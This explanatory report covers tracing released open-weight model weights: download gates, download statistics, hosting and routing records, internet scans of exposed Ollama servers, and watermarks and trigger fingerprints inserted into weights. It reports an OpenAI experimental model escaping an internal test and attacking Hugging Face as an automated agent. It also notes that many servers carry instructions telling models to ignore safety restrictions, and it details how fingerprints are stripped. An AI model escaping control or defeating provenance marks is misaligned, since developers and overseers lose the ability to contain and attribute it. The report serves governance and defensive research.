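# Tracing Who Uses Released AI Model Weights, and for What

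## What a developer can no longer see once weights are published

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and a fairly short program uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone who has the file can run the model or change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) release models this way. In August 2025, OpenAI released a pair of open-weight models named gpt-oss, its first since 2019.

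According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB (about 65 billion bytes) and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have, and either file fits on a cheap external drive.

An open-weight release provides a model's weights, but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders therefore usually have the finished weights but no record of how the developer made them, so only the developer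 can use identification methods that need that record.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

Instead of publishing the weights of their main models, Anthropic and OpenAI keep them on servers they control, and customers send prompts through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). The provider therefore has the customer's account and handles the text of every prompt and answer. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), this lets the provider check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce a usage policy. The provider can also withdraw a model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned everyone to the previous version, which it could not do for gpt-oss, whose weights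 it has published.

A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable weights, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no means of rescinding access, and no means of monitoring or moderating use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that removal by a hosting platform is a real barrier to casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere. Some releases have no central download page to delete. For example, Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes, exists to avoid control by one party.

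Other companies may still see some of how a model is used after its weights are published. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish running a model on one's own hardware, running it on rented cloud machines, and paying another company to run it. In the last case, that company holds the accounts and prompts. Users of large models have more reason to rent, because the hardware is expensive. Even when compressed, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end processors, which Solaiman and colleagues price at $200,000 or more, excluding servers. Large and heavily used models are therefore more likely to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA counts this among the factors that determine how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. Such tools are much harder to use against a small model on a private machine.

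### How people alter released weights

Many users change the weights before using them. The released model is then the base model, and the changed one is a derivative. A chain of base models and derivatives is a lineage, and each step in it is a hop.

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and can change every weight. A low-rank adapter has a similar effect but trains far fewer numbers. It leaves a table of original weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (about 16.8 million numbers), an adapter of rank 16 adds only 131,072, less than one per cent. People share adapters as small separate files or merge them permanently into the weights.

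Three other operations need no new data. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. OpenAI used 4.25 bits per weight for most of the weights in gpt-oss. At the more usual 16 bits, the larger model would take up about 218 GiB. Pruning removes weights or whole parts of the network that contribute little. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so the derivative has several parents.

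Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. This passes on behaviour but no weights, so comparing the two models' weights may not reveal any connection. The names of distilled models can be misleading. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by further training Meta's Llama weights on answers from its own R1 model, so the new model's weights derive from Llama, but much of its way of reasoning comes from R1.

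The person who alters a model is often not the person who uses it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the download history of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open weights, and found a growing group of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's base models. Several intermediaries may stand between the original developer and an end user, and they may be in different countries.

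### Which model, who, and for what purpose

Someone tracing a system built on released weights may want to know which model it came from, who built or runs it, or what they use it for. People often conflate these questions, and most technical work addresses only the first. Casper and colleagues describe the field of model provenance as answering "What model is this?" and how it has been modified since release, which are both questions about the file. Even these answers can be partial. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Witness Overlap* that many tests rely on evidence that two models are related, which does not by itself establish which came first.

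A perfect match with Llama would establish that a model's weights originally came from Meta, but not who fine-tuned them or who is running them now. It also wouldn't reveal what they are used for, since the same weights can draft legal letters or phishing emails.

Good records of an attack may not be enough to identify the model that carried it out or the organisation behind it. In 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion and logged the attacker's commands. But its disclosure, as the non-profit OpenMined recounts in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, attributed the attack to an automated agent running an unidentified model. The company did not know whether this was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. The answer came five days later, when OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that an experimental model of its own had escaped from an internal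 test.

### An invented example

A software firm might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on old case files and sell it to a government agency under a new product name. The agency might then use it to rank applications for residence permits and draft letters to applicants. None of this would be unusual or necessarily improper.

The download passes through a hosting platform, which can record the account or network address behind the request. Platforms do keep such records. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used internal data more precise than the public counters to count at most one download per user per day. Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chipmaker had agreed to buy the company, so those records may soon have a new owner. But if the firm's engineer copies the file from a colleague's drive, the platform has no record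 of it.

When a firm fine-tunes a released model and sells the result to an agency, the fine-tuning leaves logs on the firm's machines. If the firm rents machines, the cloud company also has an account and an invoice for processor time, but not necessarily a record of which model ran. The sale produces a contract. The licence may also require the firm to name the base model. Meta's terms for Llama 3, for instance, require products to carry the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". If the firm leaves that label out, even the agency may not know which model it bought.

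| Step | Trace | Who holds it | What it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the model | Original weights, training records | Developer; the public has the weights | Which model, as a reference for comparison |
| Firm downloads it | Account or network address, time, file name | Hosting platform | Who took which model |
| Firm fine-tunes it | Training logs, altered weights, cloud invoices | Firm, and any cloud company it rents from | Which model, who altered it |
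| Firm sells it | Contract, invoice, product documents | Firm and agency | Who, and the declared purpose |
| Agency runs it | Prompts, answers, staff accounts | Agency | The actual purpose |
| Applicants get letters | Output text | Applicants | Possibly which model |

The developer's private records cover only the first row of the table, and no other party has the information in every row. The platform could name the firm but has no record of the agency. The agency knows its own purpose but may know nothing about the base model. Combining their information requires cooperation, legal compulsion or a leak. The actual purpose may also differ from the declared one, and only the agency's own records would show this.

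### What an examiner has to work with

Suppose an outsider wants to establish what the agency's product is built from. A court-appointed expert might receive the weights and so have white-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as full access to the system, including the intermediate values it computes and the ability to fine-tune it. The expert could then compare the weights number by number with those of published base models.

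If the agency puts the product behind a public chat page, anyone can send it prompts and read the answers, which is called black-box access. This is much easier to get than access to the weights, but the evidence is weaker. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a significant gap in reliability between tests of outputs and tests of weights, because a model's outputs vary from one run to the next while its weights don't change. Some services also return the probability of each word, which gives the examiner more to measure, but many return only the words. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that a closed service may contain several models, with hidden processing before and after them, so a telling refusal or turn of phrase might come from a filter that the firm added.

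An applicant with a rejection letter has only output text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, call this the observational setting and give the example of a developer who suspects that a social media bot runs on its model but has only the account's posts as evidence. Identifying a model from text alone is strictly harder than identifying it by sending prompts, since anyone who can send prompts can also generate as much text as they like. Logs of ordinary use fall between these two cases. *READER* (2026) considers an examiner who has both prompts and answers but did not choose the prompts, and so cannot put the same questions to two models.

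Finally, a journalist may have only documents, such as a tender, a contract or a product manual. This seems the worst position for identifying the model, because documents can be wrong or omit the base model, but it is often the best for learning who uses the model and for what. An expert with the complete weights might guess from the fine-tuning that the product handles immigration cases, but would not find the agency's name or how it uses the rankings. The contract could supply the name and at least the official purpose.

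### Who wants to know, and who has reason to stay unknown

Developers want to know whether others respect their licences, but an alteration to a model is not enough on its own to show that someone is hiding its origin. Honest users routinely fine-tune, quantize, prune and merge models, although the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) treats these as things an adversary does to a stolen model, possibly to remove evidence of ownership.

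Safety researchers want to find out where dangerous derivatives come from and how far they have spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation among its priorities, on the ground that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public. Security agencies need to attribute attacks. Regulators need to know whom to hold responsible, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as unclear when one party releases a model and another modifies it for harm. These needs have become more pressing as open models have improved. Mozilla puts the best of them only about four months behind the leading closed models.

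Developers have published little on the subject. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards for ten widely downloaded language model families and several image and video models, and found no mention of provenance techniques. They acknowledge that developers may be using such techniques without disclosing them.

Users can also have good reasons for not wanting to be traced. Hospitals and banks may not want to send confidential data to an outside company, and NTIA recognises that running models locally avoids this. Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate its own break-in because commercial providers' safeguards blocked it from processing logs full of attack code, so its security team used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Lee (2026) used the model DeepSeek Uncensored to look into tools for a leaked dataset about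 some 41,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. A reporter is unlikely to want a provider to keep a record of such work.

In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, points out that a dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model leaves a record that a government can later request from the company. He concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the assistants activists need. Some of the people with the most to fear will therefore use rented machines, where their privacy depends on the company that operates them.

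These objections mostly concern who is using a model and for what. A test can show that a commercial product runs on Llama weights without revealing anything about the product's users. Requiring every local copy to report back would expose much more about users, and the requirement would apply to the dissident as much as to the agency in the example.

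## What download pages, hosting companies and network scans record

Developers don't receive usage data from the weights they release, but others keep records related to their use. Platforms log downloads, hosting companies bill their customers, and security researchers scan the internet for publicly reachable machines that run models. All of these records are kept for reasons other than tracing models, and each has gaps that result from its original purpose.

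### Forms in front of the download

Some developers make people fill in a form before downloading a model, which Hugging Face calls gating. Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* page requires the applicant's legal name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. None of these fields covers how the applicant plans to use the model. Meta uses a similar form on Hugging Face. Meta's test copy of that form's settings also includes a field for the applicant's location, worked out from their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

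According to Meta's guide *Hugging Face*, the company reviews this information, which can take a few days, and emails the people it approves. The guide does not explain what the reviewers check, and it does not mention identity documents or proof of employment.

Meta refuses some requests for access to its models. In the forum post *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an independent developer in China complained that Meta had refused access to an image model without giving a reason. The developer promised not to use it for surveillance or military work, but Meta had no way to verify this from the form. In another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had been approved by Meta on Llama.com but refused on another site. Someone replied that Meta's staff decide these requests by hand and that anyone who looks can find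 other copies.

Many gates grant access without any review. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes automatic approval as the default, so users get access as soon as they agree to share their contact details. The publisher keeps a list of accepted users and can later remove someone from it, but this only prevents further downloads. Some forms mainly serve to create a contract. The Swiss model family Apertus has a permissive licence and a gate that, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), records users' agreement to an acceptable-use policy. In a dispute, such a record could help show that someone accepted the terms, but not whether they followed them.

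Gates also cover few downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that gated models accounted for about 3.6% of 2025 downloads among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face.

Anyone who doesn't want to fill in the form can look for a copy that doesn't require it. The Llama 2 licence, which Meta displays on its own gated download page, lets holders redistribute the weights if they pass on the licence and a copyright notice, but doesn't require them to make recipients fill in the form. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argues that gating in general is easy to circumvent because neither fine-tuned versions nor direct copies have to keep the original's controls.

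Redistributed copies are common, at least for models whose safety training has been removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed redistributions, 52% of which came from three uploaders. The names collected by a gated download page therefore cover the first recipients at most.

### What a download count measures

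Hugging Face counts downloads whether or not a model has a gate. A model usually consists of many files, so the platform counts requests for just one of them, by default a small settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, a request for information about the file (a HEAD request) counts the same as a request for the file itself. Software can therefore add to the total without fetching any weights.

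Downloads are counted differently for GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Each GGUF file contains a complete model, so each file downloaded counts separately. If a publisher offers one model at ten levels of compression, a person who downloads all ten files adds ten to the count.

Automated programs inflate download counts further. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, whose automated tests download the old model OPT-125M every time they run, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

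Undercounting is harder to correct than overcounting. A company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and offer it to a million customers, and the platform records a single download. Some overcounting also remains even if the platform counts each user only once a day, since a student whose script fetches the same model every morning still adds 365 downloads in a year. In the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported all-time counts that fell from one day to the next, and they could not tell whether this was a correction or an error.

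Organisations that release models can buy more detailed data from Hugging Face. *Publisher Analytics* gives them daily totals for each of their models, and a further add-on exports a log with one line per request, including the time, the model, the country, the region or city and the downloading software. In place of the user's identity, the log has a hash, which is a code computed from the user ID (or from the IP address, if the person was not logged in) that nobody can turn back into the original. Hugging Face has the account itself, but a developer could see only that the same account fetched, for example, four of its models from Jakarta, and not whose account it was.

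These logs cover only what the developer published under its own name. If someone downloads a compressed copy of Llama from a repackager's page, the request appears in the repackager's statistics but not in Meta's log.

An organisation may not know which models its own members have downloaded. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows administrators how much data each member downloaded and the date of their last download, but not which models they took, and the platform keeps this data for 90 days. In the invented example of the firm that sells a product to an immigration agency, its managers could not use that page to find out which model their engineer had chosen.

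### Who supplies the models people download

Longpre and colleagues did the fullest analysis of download records, using Hugging Face's internal data from June 2020 to August 2025. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the platform's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

They also took each week's 200 most downloaded models, 2,875 in all, and paid annotators to record details that the platform's own fields often lack, such as the base model. Their main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, to keep old models that software fetches automatically from dominating the results.

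Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. In the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations supplied 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%, which put China ahead for the first time. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team made up most of the Chinese share. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) together had over 22%, more than either country.

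These national figures show where the organisation that uploaded the model has its headquarters, not where the users are. Models uploaded by individuals and international online groups accounted for a further 57.6% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues did not assign these uploaders a country, in order to protect privacy in the case of individuals. The comparison between China and the United States therefore covers only about a third of downloads, and when an online group repackages a Chinese model, its downloads can count as the group's.

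The study has much less on who adopts the models, and the clearest hint is the models' size. In 2025 the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had 406 million, small enough for a phone. A minority of users with powerful hardware raise the average. The data also omit models that their publishers had deleted or made private by the time of collection. This is a serious gap for anyone studying misuse, because a platform may well have removed the worst models.

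In the first version of their paper, from December 2025, Longpre and colleagues presented download shares as a measure of market power. In a revised version, they describe the shares as a proxy for attention and reuse, and caution against treating them as measures of deployment, revenue or national strength. The revised reading seems right. Downloads are good evidence that interest has shifted towards Chinese models, but they don't reliably show how much those models are used.

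### What hosting companies see

Records of actual use exist mainly where one company runs a model for others. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within three days demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it had stopped accepting new subscriptions. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company still planned to publish the weights, which would let other companies serve the model from their own machines.

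K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they would take up 1.4 trillion bytes, so just holding them would require eighteen 80 GB processors, whereas gpt-oss-120b can run on one. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore need a hosting company, which will have a record of them.

When several companies host a model, the records are split between them. Meta names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Databricks and many others as companies that host or distribute Llama. A host that runs the model has the customer's account, prompts and answers, just as the provider of a closed model does. It also measures the volume of text in tokens, the words and fragments of words by which most hosts bill. Unless the law imposes a duty, the host largely decides how carefully to check who its customers are.

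The prompts can show directly what someone uses a model for, which forms and download logs cannot. If the firm in the example ran its product on a hosted copy of Llama, applicants' case files would pass through the host's servers. But the account would be in the firm's name, so the host might have to infer from the prompts that the real user was a government agency. The host might also have promised its customers not to store or read their prompts. Meta would ordinarily see neither the account nor the prompts.

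A routing service adds another company between the customer and the host. OpenRouter, the best known, lets customers use models from many hosts through a single account. It can count tokens across all of those hosts, while the host running the model may know only that the request came through OpenRouter.

OpenRouter's rankings of the models its customers use are one of the few public sources on usage rather than downloads. Longpre and colleagues decided against using them because they found the selection of models and the user base too limited, and the numbers skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. The rankings would not include a bank that has its own contract with Anthropic or runs Qwen on its own servers.

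### The claim that most American tokens go to Chinese models

In early December 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Chinese companies' open models account for over 60% of the AI tokens consumed in the United States. He made the remark in a Bloomberg interview while arguing that the United States needs open models of its own. The Chinese news portal China.com (中华网) summarised the interview in *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案*, which gives no data source for the figure.

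Nobody can count all the tokens used in a country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know their own totals, and each hosting company knows how many it serves, but no outside company counts the tokens processed by models on private machines. Any national total must therefore be based on a sample or an estimate.

Traffic through a routing service such as OpenRouter is one record of use. Chinese open models could well account for 60% of the tokens there, but the bias that deterred Longpre and colleagues would make that share a poor guide to use across the whole country.

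The other is a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which 中华网 reports next to Michael's remark. In the survey, Chinese models received 89% of American companies' spending on open models, with 61% going to Moonshot's Kimi alone and 7% to Llama. This is a much narrower claim because it leaves out spending on closed models. If Chinese models also had 89% of the tokens that go to open models, open models would need about two thirds of all tokens for the Chinese share of the total to reach 60% (0.60 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 0.67). Research from 2025 by Nagle and Yue, which Longpre and colleagues cite, put closed models at 80% of usage, so the open share would have had to more than triple in about a year.

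Price differences make such a shift more plausible. Chinese open models cost 60 to 90% less than the main closed American ones, according to OpenRouter data cited by the commentator 数码选购课 (2026) in *美超六成AI词元用中国模型，背后藏着啥行业真相啊？*. At those prices, a dollar buys 2.5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a model with a small share of spending can have a large share of tokens.

Still, Michael's figure is much more plausible as a share of open-model tokens, or of one service's traffic, than as a share of everything Americans use. It should not be used to measure national use until someone publishes the data behind it.

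### Scanning for models on private machines

A few privately run models are visible over the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. If the owner changes one setting and no firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can find the program and send it prompts.

*Silent Brothers* reports that SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. About 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than a hundred times (about 23,000 machines) produced nearly 76% of all observations. Home internet addresses often change, so the total may count some computers more than once.

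Llama was the most common model family in the scan, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted machines, observations or days online. However, the family names come from labels that the software reports, which are weaker evidence of origin than a comparison of weights.

The researchers learned much less about who owned the machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of them were in China. An internet address usually identifies a network operator, such as a broadband provider or a cloud company, and only that operator can link the address to a customer. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16 to 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

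The data gave only hints about what the machines were used for. Over 48% advertised tool calling, which lets a model run functions in other software, so their owners had probably set them up for more than conversation. At least 201 had standing instructions for the model to ignore its safety restrictions. A fraudster, a novelist or a security researcher might write such instructions.

The scan probably missed most local use. It could not detect computers that were offline, behind a company firewall or running Ollama with its default setting, and it did not look for programs other than Ollama. A competent agency would run its permit-ranking system on an internal network, where no scan would find it. Scanning mostly finds people who are careless or don't mind being found, so the results are a poor basis for estimating how many people run models in secret.

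### Which question each record can answer

An investigator who wants to know what someone uses a model for should start with whoever processes the prompts. There are more places to look for answers to the other two questions, but most of them lead to an intermediary.

| Record | Which model? | Who? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access form | The model requested | The first recipient, by their own account | Rarely, and only as declared |
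| Download log | The file requested | An account or address, which the developer sees only as a code | No |
| Hosting company's records | The model it serves | The account holder, who may be acting for someone else | Yes, if the host keeps and reads prompts |
| Routing service's records | The model the customer selected | The account holder | Yes, on the same condition |
| Network scan | The label the software gives out | A network and rough location, seldom an owner | Occasional hints from settings |

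## Secret marks placed in the weights before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can put a secret signal in its weights. If a suspect model later shows the same signal, it almost certainly descends from that release. The signal must not harm the model's performance, must survive fine-tuning and compression, and must be so unlikely to appear in an unrelated model that chance cannot explain a match.

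Researchers call these inserted marks "watermarks" or "fingerprints", without much consistency. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same technique under both names. They propose keeping "watermark" for signals someone adds and "fingerprint" for features a model has anyway, but the papers on several of the best-known inserted marks have "fingerprint" in their titles. Unlike watermarks in generated text, these marks are not meant to show up in a model's ordinary answers.

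### Marks read from the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed the first scheme of this kind. They tested it on a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories, but the method can be used on other networks.

The owner picks one layer and reduces its weights to a list of numbers, w. In the main experiment, w has 576 numbers, each an average over the layer's 64 filters (the pattern detectors of an image network). The owner also generates a secret matrix X of random numbers, with one column for each number in w and one row for each bit of the mark.

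To read a bit, the owner multiplies each number in w by the number in the same position in that bit's row and adds up the results. A sum of zero or more counts as 1, and a negative sum counts as 0. For example, if w had only three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the secret row were 1, 2, −0.5, the sum would be 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the bit would be 0. To change the bit to 1, the owner could raise the first weight to 0.5, which would make the sum 0.1.

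The owner gets the weights to shift during training. Training normally lowers one number, the loss, which measures how badly the network does its task. Uchida and colleagues add a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × mark loss

For each bit, the mark loss squashes the sum into a number y between 0 and 1. The penalty is −log y if the bit should be 1 and −log(1 − y) if it should be 0. If the owner wants a 1, a sum of 2 gives a penalty of 0.13, but a sum of −2 gives a penalty of 2.13. The team set λ to 0.01. Many settings of a large network's weights do the task about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one that also contains the mark.

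The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test pictures, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. All 256 bits of the mark were still correct after fine-tuning, and after pruning removed 65% of the marked layer's weights. When pruning removed 80%, two bits were wrong. Marking a finished network without continuing to train it on its task worked badly, because the settings that got every bit right raised the error rate above 10%.

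An unmarked network also produces 256 bits, but each has an even chance of matching the mark, so only about half will match. The chance that all of them match is 1 in 2^256, a number with 78 digits. A mark can still be recognized when many of its bits are wrong. When Uchida and colleagues wrote a second mark over the first, up to 30.9% of the original bits came out wrong, depending on the layer. In the worst case, about 177 bits would still be right, and fewer than one unmarked network in a billion would match that many by chance.

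Reordering is a more serious problem. The order of the units inside a network is largely arbitrary, and a consistently reordered network gives exactly the same answers, but the owner's secret matrix then multiplies the wrong numbers. Someone can also increase some weights and decrease others to compensate, without changing the answers.

*Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases its mark on quantities that such changes do not alter. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses two tables of weights, Q and K, to work out which words in a text are relevant to each other. The result depends only on the product of Q and K, which stays the same if someone doubles every number in Q and halves every number in K.

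The owner calculates this product for a selection of words to get a table, A. The owner then puts the mark in the embedding table, where each token has its own row of numbers. At each of 50 secret positions, the owner scrambles the row into a secret order and solves a set of equations for 5 to 20 of its numbers, so that multiplying the scrambled row by A gives zero. The secret orders serve as the key, and the whole process requires no training.

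To look for the mark, the owner first undoes any reordering by comparing the suspect's embedding table with the original. The owner then multiplies by A again, using the secret orders and a batch of random ones. A position counts as a hit if the secret order gives a result closer to zero than at least 80% of the random orders do, and at least 30 hits out of 50 establish the mark. A wrong key would get about ten hits by chance. Even if 100,000 users each have a key, the chance that any wrong key reaches 30 is 0.007%.

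In tests on three language models, most positions were still hits after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues calculate that if 80% of positions are hits, the owner finds the mark 99.96% of the time. Quantization to eight or four bits made no difference, except in one small model at four bits, where detection fell to 84%.

Both schemes require white-box access, and Guo and colleagues' also requires the owner to have kept the original.

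### Secret questions with agreed answers

A trigger is a secret prompt that makes a marked model give a preset answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give. The developer can check for the mark by sending the prompt to any service that runs the suspect model.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) uses ten triggers. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random fragments of the model's vocabulary, followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The correct response to every trigger is ハリネズミ, Japanese for hedgehog. The developer fine-tunes the model on these ten pairs and on fifty ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, which keep it from producing nonsense in response to other prompts. For a model with 13 billion weights, this takes less than a minute on one data-centre processor. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it the ten triggers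 and counts how many times it answers ハリネズミ.

Because all ten triggers share an answer, matches on them are not independent. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) avoid this by calculating a separate answer for each trigger. The developer writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the developer computes a hash (a fixed-length code) from that question and the full lists of questions and answers. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, determines which answer on the list is used. Changing a single letter in any question changes all ten hashes. The developer then trains the model until it gives each question's assigned answer with at least 90% probability.

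The hash works like a 256-sided die, so on average an unrelated model can't match more than one trigger in 256, whatever it tends to say. The chance that it matches exactly three out of ten is

120 × (1/256)³ × (255/256)⁷ ≈ 0.000007

or about seven in a million, where 120 is the number of ways to choose three triggers from ten.

Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches. At 1 in 256 per trigger, about one unrelated model in 1,500 would pass. They found the real chance per trigger to be below 1 in 1,000, because many of a model's possible responses aren't on the list. At 1 in 1,000, about one unrelated model in 22,000 would pass. That is low enough for checking a single suspect model, but not for searching a whole platform. A search of 1.88 million models, the number Longpre and colleagues counted on Hugging Face, would produce about 84 false accusations. Requiring a third match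 would probably leave none.

Triggers can also stop working once they are used. Testing a service shows its operator the prompt, which the operator can then block, and if the developer has to prove its case in public, every other operator can block it too. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore assume that in the worst case each trigger works only once, and try to insert as many as possible.

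Earlier schemes that paired natural questions with random answers damaged the model after a few hundred triggers, because training had to teach it answers it would otherwise almost never give. Nasery and colleagues choose answers that are unusual but sensible. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, set aside the top ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. They inserted 24,576 triggers into Llama-3.1-8B this way without a significant drop in performance.

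The disadvantage is that an unrelated model might well give a sensible answer by itself, in the worst case a third of the time. Each match is weaker evidence, so the developer needs more of them. If the developer sends 100 triggers and requires more than 60 matches, the false positive rate is below one in a million by the team's formula.

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) marks a model by fine-tuning it to memorise 100 ordinary news texts, rather than by teaching it agreed answers. The examiner then compares the probability the suspect model gives each text with the probability it gives slightly reworded versions. A memorised text scores clearly higher. The examiner makes the same comparison with a reference model trained on 1,000 similar texts and subtracts the result, so that common phrases aren't mistaken for memorised text. The queries look like normal text, but the method works only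 on services that return the probability of each token.

### How many triggers survive

All four teams fine-tuned their marked models on other data and then tested them again.

| Scheme | What the developer inserts | What the examiner needs | Survival after fine-tuning, as its inventors report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* | 10 prompts with one shared answer | The weights for the strongest version, otherwise only answers | 100% with the weights; 32–78% for the simple black-box version; 75–100% for a black-box version that hides the secret in a dialogue |
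| Russinovich and colleagues | 10 questions with hashed answers | Answers | A 99% chance of two right answers within 25 attempts for a chat model, and within 270 for a base model |
| Nasery and colleagues | Up to 24,576 questions with unusual answers | Answers | 77% of 1,024 triggers; over 60% of 8,192 |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 ordinary texts | Token probabilities | 15–98% of texts |

Even a low percentage of recognised texts can be evidence that a model is related to the marked one. Xu and colleagues count a text as recognised only if it passes a threshold that at most 5% of unfamiliar texts pass. If 15 out of 100 texts pass, that is three times as many as expected, and assuming the texts are independent, it would happen by luck with only about one unrelated model in 7,000.

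The schemes did much worse when other teams tested them. Xu and colleagues marked four models with Chain & Hash and fine-tuned each on three datasets, and no triggers survived in any of the twelve cases. Instructional Fingerprinting kept 75 to 100% of its triggers on a Mistral model but none on two Llama models. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), two earlier trigger schemes kept 0 to 40% of their triggers.

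Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap, and Xu and colleagues discuss why their results for Instructional Fingerprinting differ from the published ones. But a developer cannot control how strangers fine-tune its model, so the inventors' figures are best read as what a scheme can achieve under conditions they chose.

Standing instructions can stop a trigger from working even if nobody has changed the weights. Russinovich and colleagues found this when they told marked models to talk like a pirate, or to refuse any question that wasn't about the weather. They fixed the problem by adding many such instructions to the training. Triggers made of random tokens then worked more than 99% of the time, and triggers written as natural questions worked 83% of the time on average. This matters for the immigration agency in the invented example, because its assistant might well refuse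 to discuss anything except residence permits.

Merging a marked model with another model weakens the mark. Xu and colleagues combined a marked Mistral model with an unmarked one in various proportions. Their mark, a set of memorised texts, was still recognisable when the marked model contributed only 10%, while the Chain & Hash mark had faded badly even when the marked model contributed 70%. A match in a merged model identifies one of the models it was made from, but not the others.

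An operator can also try to defeat a mark with an attack tailored to the weaknesses of a particular scheme. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) did this to ten schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, including Chain & Hash, Instructional Fingerprinting and the large-scale triggers. Between 94 and 100% of the checks failed for nine of the schemes, and 65% failed for the tenth, while the models stayed useful to ordinary customers. Finding a mark is still strong evidence of descent, but failing to find one is almost no evidence against descent when the suspect has a reason to hide it. Triggers should mostly catch companies that ignore a licence without trying to hide it.

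### A different mark for each recipient

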